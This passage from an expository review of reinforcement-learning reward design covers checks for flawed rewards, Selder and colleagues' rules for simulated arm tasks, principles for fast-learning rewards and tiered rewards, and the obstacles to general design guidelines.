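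| tuning the reward until the agent behaves well | a warning | use observed behaviour only to measure outcomes better or to tune separate shaping |
| a missing discount factor, time step, ending condition or part of the reward | a warning | publish the full description and the reasons for it |

Most of these checks need no training. For example, the designer can take a recorded episode that contains a bad habit, change it just enough to remove the habit, and calculate the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the habit.

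Overlapping terms can be hard to separate. If a driving reward penalises both collisions and repair costs, damage to the car counts twice. But the collision term also covers injuries, and the repair term also covers ordinary wear, so deleting either term would leave one of these unpenalised. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car, then removing only the last part.

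The checks can rule out some weights but rarely narrow the choice to a single set. In the earlier example of a parked car, crash returns of −99,900 and −10 million both meet a required success rate of 99.9 per cent. Designers could get exact weights by asking people at what risk of a crash they would stop driving, and asking similar questions about the other terms. A reward with eight terms has seven independent ratios, so they would need seven such answers. Some may be hard to give, since even the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, lost time and prison sentences, which have no common unit.

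The checks also deliberately leave out the learning algorithm, so passing them doesn't mean that an agent can learn from the reward, and failing one doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. In the Lunar Lander study, one participant's reward agreed fairly well with the expert's ranking, but agents trained on it rarely landed on the pad. Jaeger and colleagues' reward ranks crashing halfway through a drive above staying parked, but their agent still drove well.

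### Five rules for a simulated arm

Selder and colleagues turned their experiments into rules for designers to follow in order:

1. Include a guidance term, such as the distance to the target.
2. Add a completion bonus.
3. Adjust the bonus. If it ends the trial, raise it when the arm reaches the target without finishing the task, and lower it when training takes too long. If the arm can collect it repeatedly, keep it low.
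4. Start without an effort term, and add one if the movement is unstable, for example if the arm trembles.
5. Balance distance against effort. If the arm doesn't approach the target, lower the effort weight or raise the distance weight. If the movement is unstable, do the opposite.

They then tested the rules on the typing and toy-car tasks described earlier. For typing, they used a distance term and a bonus of 30, which was large because a correct key press ended the episode. After 2 million training steps, at most 10 per cent of characters were wrong. Earlier work had needed 5 million steps and two-stage training to get below 10 per cent. Adding an effort term gave an error rate below 20 per cent, so it did not obviously improve accuracy.

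In the toy-car task, the arm could collect the bonus for many steps, so Selder and colleagues set its value to 1. After 200 million training steps, the arm parked the car in every test episode. A second bonus for touching the joystick made the car slightly faster, and the success rate stayed at 100 per cent.

The rules give no formula for setting the bonus to 30 or 1, but both values fall within the ranges that had worked for button pressing and tracking. At least across these arm tasks, a designer could have started from the earlier numbers. But the people who wrote the rules also tested them. A stronger test would give the rules to some designers and not to others, as Muslimani and colleagues did with their alignment coefficient.

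Tracking is an exception to the advice to include both guidance and a bonus, since the bonus alone was enough. The arm also mostly stayed closer to the sphere with only distance and effort terms than with a bonus added, and Selder and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus was mostly unnecessary.

The rule for balancing distance and effort gives the direction in which to change a weight but not the amount, so the designer still has to tune it by hand. This is easier when the workable range is wide. In button pressing, effort weights from about 0.2 to 2 generally worked. A designer who started at 100 and divided by ten after each failure would reach that range on the third run, after one and a half to nine days of training.

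The two remedies in that rule also have different effects. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the bonus, 1 for distance and 2 for effort, and the arm doesn't approach the target. Halving the effort weight gives 0.5, 1 and 1. Doubling the distance weight gives 0.5, 2 and 2, which has the same best policies as 0.25, 1 and 1. In button pressing, a bonus of 0.25 was too small, so doubling the distance weight could get the arm to the button but stop it from pressing. Lowering the effort weight is therefore safer when the bonus is small.

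Very precise movements may need more than one fixed set of weights. In *Increasing Interaction Fidelity*, Miazga and Ebel (2025) trained a simulated arm to touch phone-screen targets with a radius of 1.5 millimetres. They began with terms for success, failure and distance, then added a penalty for wrong touches, and later another for jerky movement.

With only the initial terms, the arm hit the target in 64 per cent of episodes but made about 180 wrong touches in each successful one. Without staging, and presumably with all the penalties from the start, it never hit the target, even when the target was four times as wide. When Miazga and Ebel added the penalties in stages and gradually made the task harder, it always succeeded, with about eight wrong touches per episode. This fits the advice to leave penalties out at first, although the result doesn't separate the effect of staging the penalties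 from that of gradually increasing the difficulty.

Selder and colleagues limit their rules to goal-directed arm tasks that need little strategy or creativity. They did not study penalties for failures such as falling over, which matter for walking robots. Starting without an effort term could still work for a walking robot. Fu and colleagues' robot tapped its feet rapidly without one, which a designer would notice. But designers already know that real motors need protecting, so they would learn little from the extra training run.

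### Rewards that agents can learn from quickly

Many reward functions have the same best policy but lead to very different learning speeds. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, looked for what the fast ones have in common and arrived at three principles:

- Penalise every step instead of only rewarding the goal.
- If subgoals earn reward, make the rewards larger as the goal gets closer.
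- Give every state its own reward only if the values are carefully designed.

Their main test was a row of 60 states with the goal at one end and a discount factor of 0.95. With a reward of 1 at the goal, wasting a step at the far end lowers the return by only 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 per step, the same wasted step lowers the return by 0.0485, about 20 times as much, so the better action is easier to identify.

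Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would remove that difference, but not the difference in exploration. If the agent's estimates start at zero and only the goal gives reward, the agent acts at random until it finds the goal. With step penalties, zero is too high an estimate, so the agent keeps trying new actions, as in the shaping experiments described earlier. The advantage of step penalties therefore depends partly on the starting estimates.

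Sowerby and colleagues made every third state a subgoal. When each subgoal gave −0.7 instead of the usual −1, the agent learned more slowly than it did without subgoal rewards. When the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal, it learned much faster. They link this difference to how far ahead the agent has to look. The rising rewards favoured the right policy at a discount factor of 0.82, whereas the equal rewards required 0.95.

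Sowerby and colleagues calculated their best rewards with a program that required the desired policy and a full model of the environment, and a designer who has both has little need for reinforcement learning. They tested mainly Q-learning in small environments, with preliminary results for one other algorithm.

### A rule that restricts the weights

The same three researchers and a colleague then developed a more practical rule. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, consider tasks in which reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the episode, and every other step earns the same reward. The rule is

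obstacle reward < step reward / (1 − γ) < goal reward

The middle quantity is the return from wandering forever. The rule makes reaching the goal better than wandering, and hitting an obstacle worse. Arriving at the goal one step later, at step t + 1 instead of t, changes the return by

γ^t·(1 − γ)·(step reward / (1 − γ) − goal reward)

Under the rule, this quantity is always negative, so delaying the goal lowers the return. It becomes positive when the obstacle reward replaces the goal reward, so delaying a collision always raises the return. Zhou and colleagues use this to prove that no other policy beats the optimal one under such a reward by being at least as likely to have reached the goal, and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, at every moment. The proof doesn't require knowing how the environment behaves.

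The rule also limits how far a designer can follow the advice to penalise steps. Suppose lava gives −1, each step −0.9 and the goal 0, with γ = 0.9. Wandering forever returns −9, so an agent far from the goal may do better by stepping into the lava, even though the rewards rank lava below a step and a step below the goal. A step penalty of 0.09 would satisfy the rule. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards with this same ranking. In 90.5 per cent of cases, some other policy beat the resulting policy by the criterion used in their proof.

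This rule comes close to the general guideline that researchers said was missing, but it doesn't determine how much risk to accept for a faster arrival. Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing intersections satisfies the inequality at any discount factor below 0.999, yet it makes crossing worthwhile for a car that crashes on almost one attempt in six. The rule also covers only rewards that depend on the state, so it can't be used to weight muscle effort.

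For tasks with subgoals, the designer sorts the states into tiers from worst to best. All rewards are zero or negative, and each tier's penalty must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times that of the next better tier. With six tiers, the worst penalty is about 11,000 times the smallest nonzero penalty at γ = 0.9, and about 100 million times at γ = 0.99. Neural networks usually need rewards on a moderate scale, and scaling these penalties down makes those of the better tiers almost indistinguishable.

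Zhou and colleagues found that agents learned faster with tiered rewards than with step penalties or a potential-based version of the tiers. This held for Q-learning in a grid with flags to collect and for PPO in three grid worlds with image observations. More tiers usually helped, but in a four-room world, agents learned fastest with five tiers and more slowly with seven or nine. These results make the advice on rising rewards more credible because it worked with different algorithms. A designer still has to know which states are better, and this is easier in a maze than for a walking robot.

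### Why are there so few general rules?

Some obstacles to general advice come from how researchers work. Selder and colleagues point out that designers rarely publish the rewards that failed. If every published arm reward includes an effort term, readers can't tell whether arms need one. Selder's team could address that question because they also trained arms without the term. They released all their policies, including the unsuccessful ones, and other researchers could do the same with little extra work.

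Incomplete descriptions of reward functions are also easy to fix. Knox and colleagues found them in nine of the ten driving papers they examined closely. If a paper leaves out the time step, for example, readers can't reuse its weights. Over a four-second trial at 20 steps per second, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 8, enough to cancel a bonus of 8, but at 60 steps per second it adds up to 24.

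Shared benchmarks are harder to build. According to Selder and colleagues, most researchers test a reward in their own set-up, and these set-ups may differ in the simulated body, the noise, the ending conditions and the algorithm. The BIRD benchmark now provides a common set-up for robot control. But Booth and colleagues' results suggest that rules based on one algorithm may fail with another, so a good benchmark should vary the algorithm too. This would be slow for muscle-driven arms, because training 450 policies one after another, at 12 to 72 hours each, takes between seven months and nearly four years.

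Differences between tasks also limit general advice. O'Reilly's *Rewards*, a chapter in a textbook on deep reinforcement learning, ends with simple guidelines but notes that reward design takes deep knowledge of the environment. For the constant-speed arm described earlier, doubling the distance cuts the largest workable effort weight to a quarter, so no number of experiments could produce a fixed weight that suits every distance. A general rule would have to be a formula that includes the distance, an inequality such as the one for tiers, or a procedure for adjusting the weights.

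People disagree about what counts as natural behaviour partly because it is hard to measure. Selder and colleagues judged movement by watching videos, and they call for more objective measures of plausibility. Recordings of real people could provide a standard for a simulated person, but the right standard is less clear for a humanoid robot with a different body, or for a car. Passengers may be frightened when a car brakes late, even if it was never in danger, and the reward function has to balance their discomfort against travel time.

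People can also agree on the facts and still want different things. Knox and colleagues note that those affected by how a car drives include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents, and that driving culture differs between regions. They suggest either designing several reward functions or letting the agent observe whose preferences apply. Sisask and colleagues' simulated cars already receive the penalty weights as an input, so one policy can serve several sets of preferences. Research can help people understand what each set of weights would lead to, but they would still have to choose between safety, speed and comfort.
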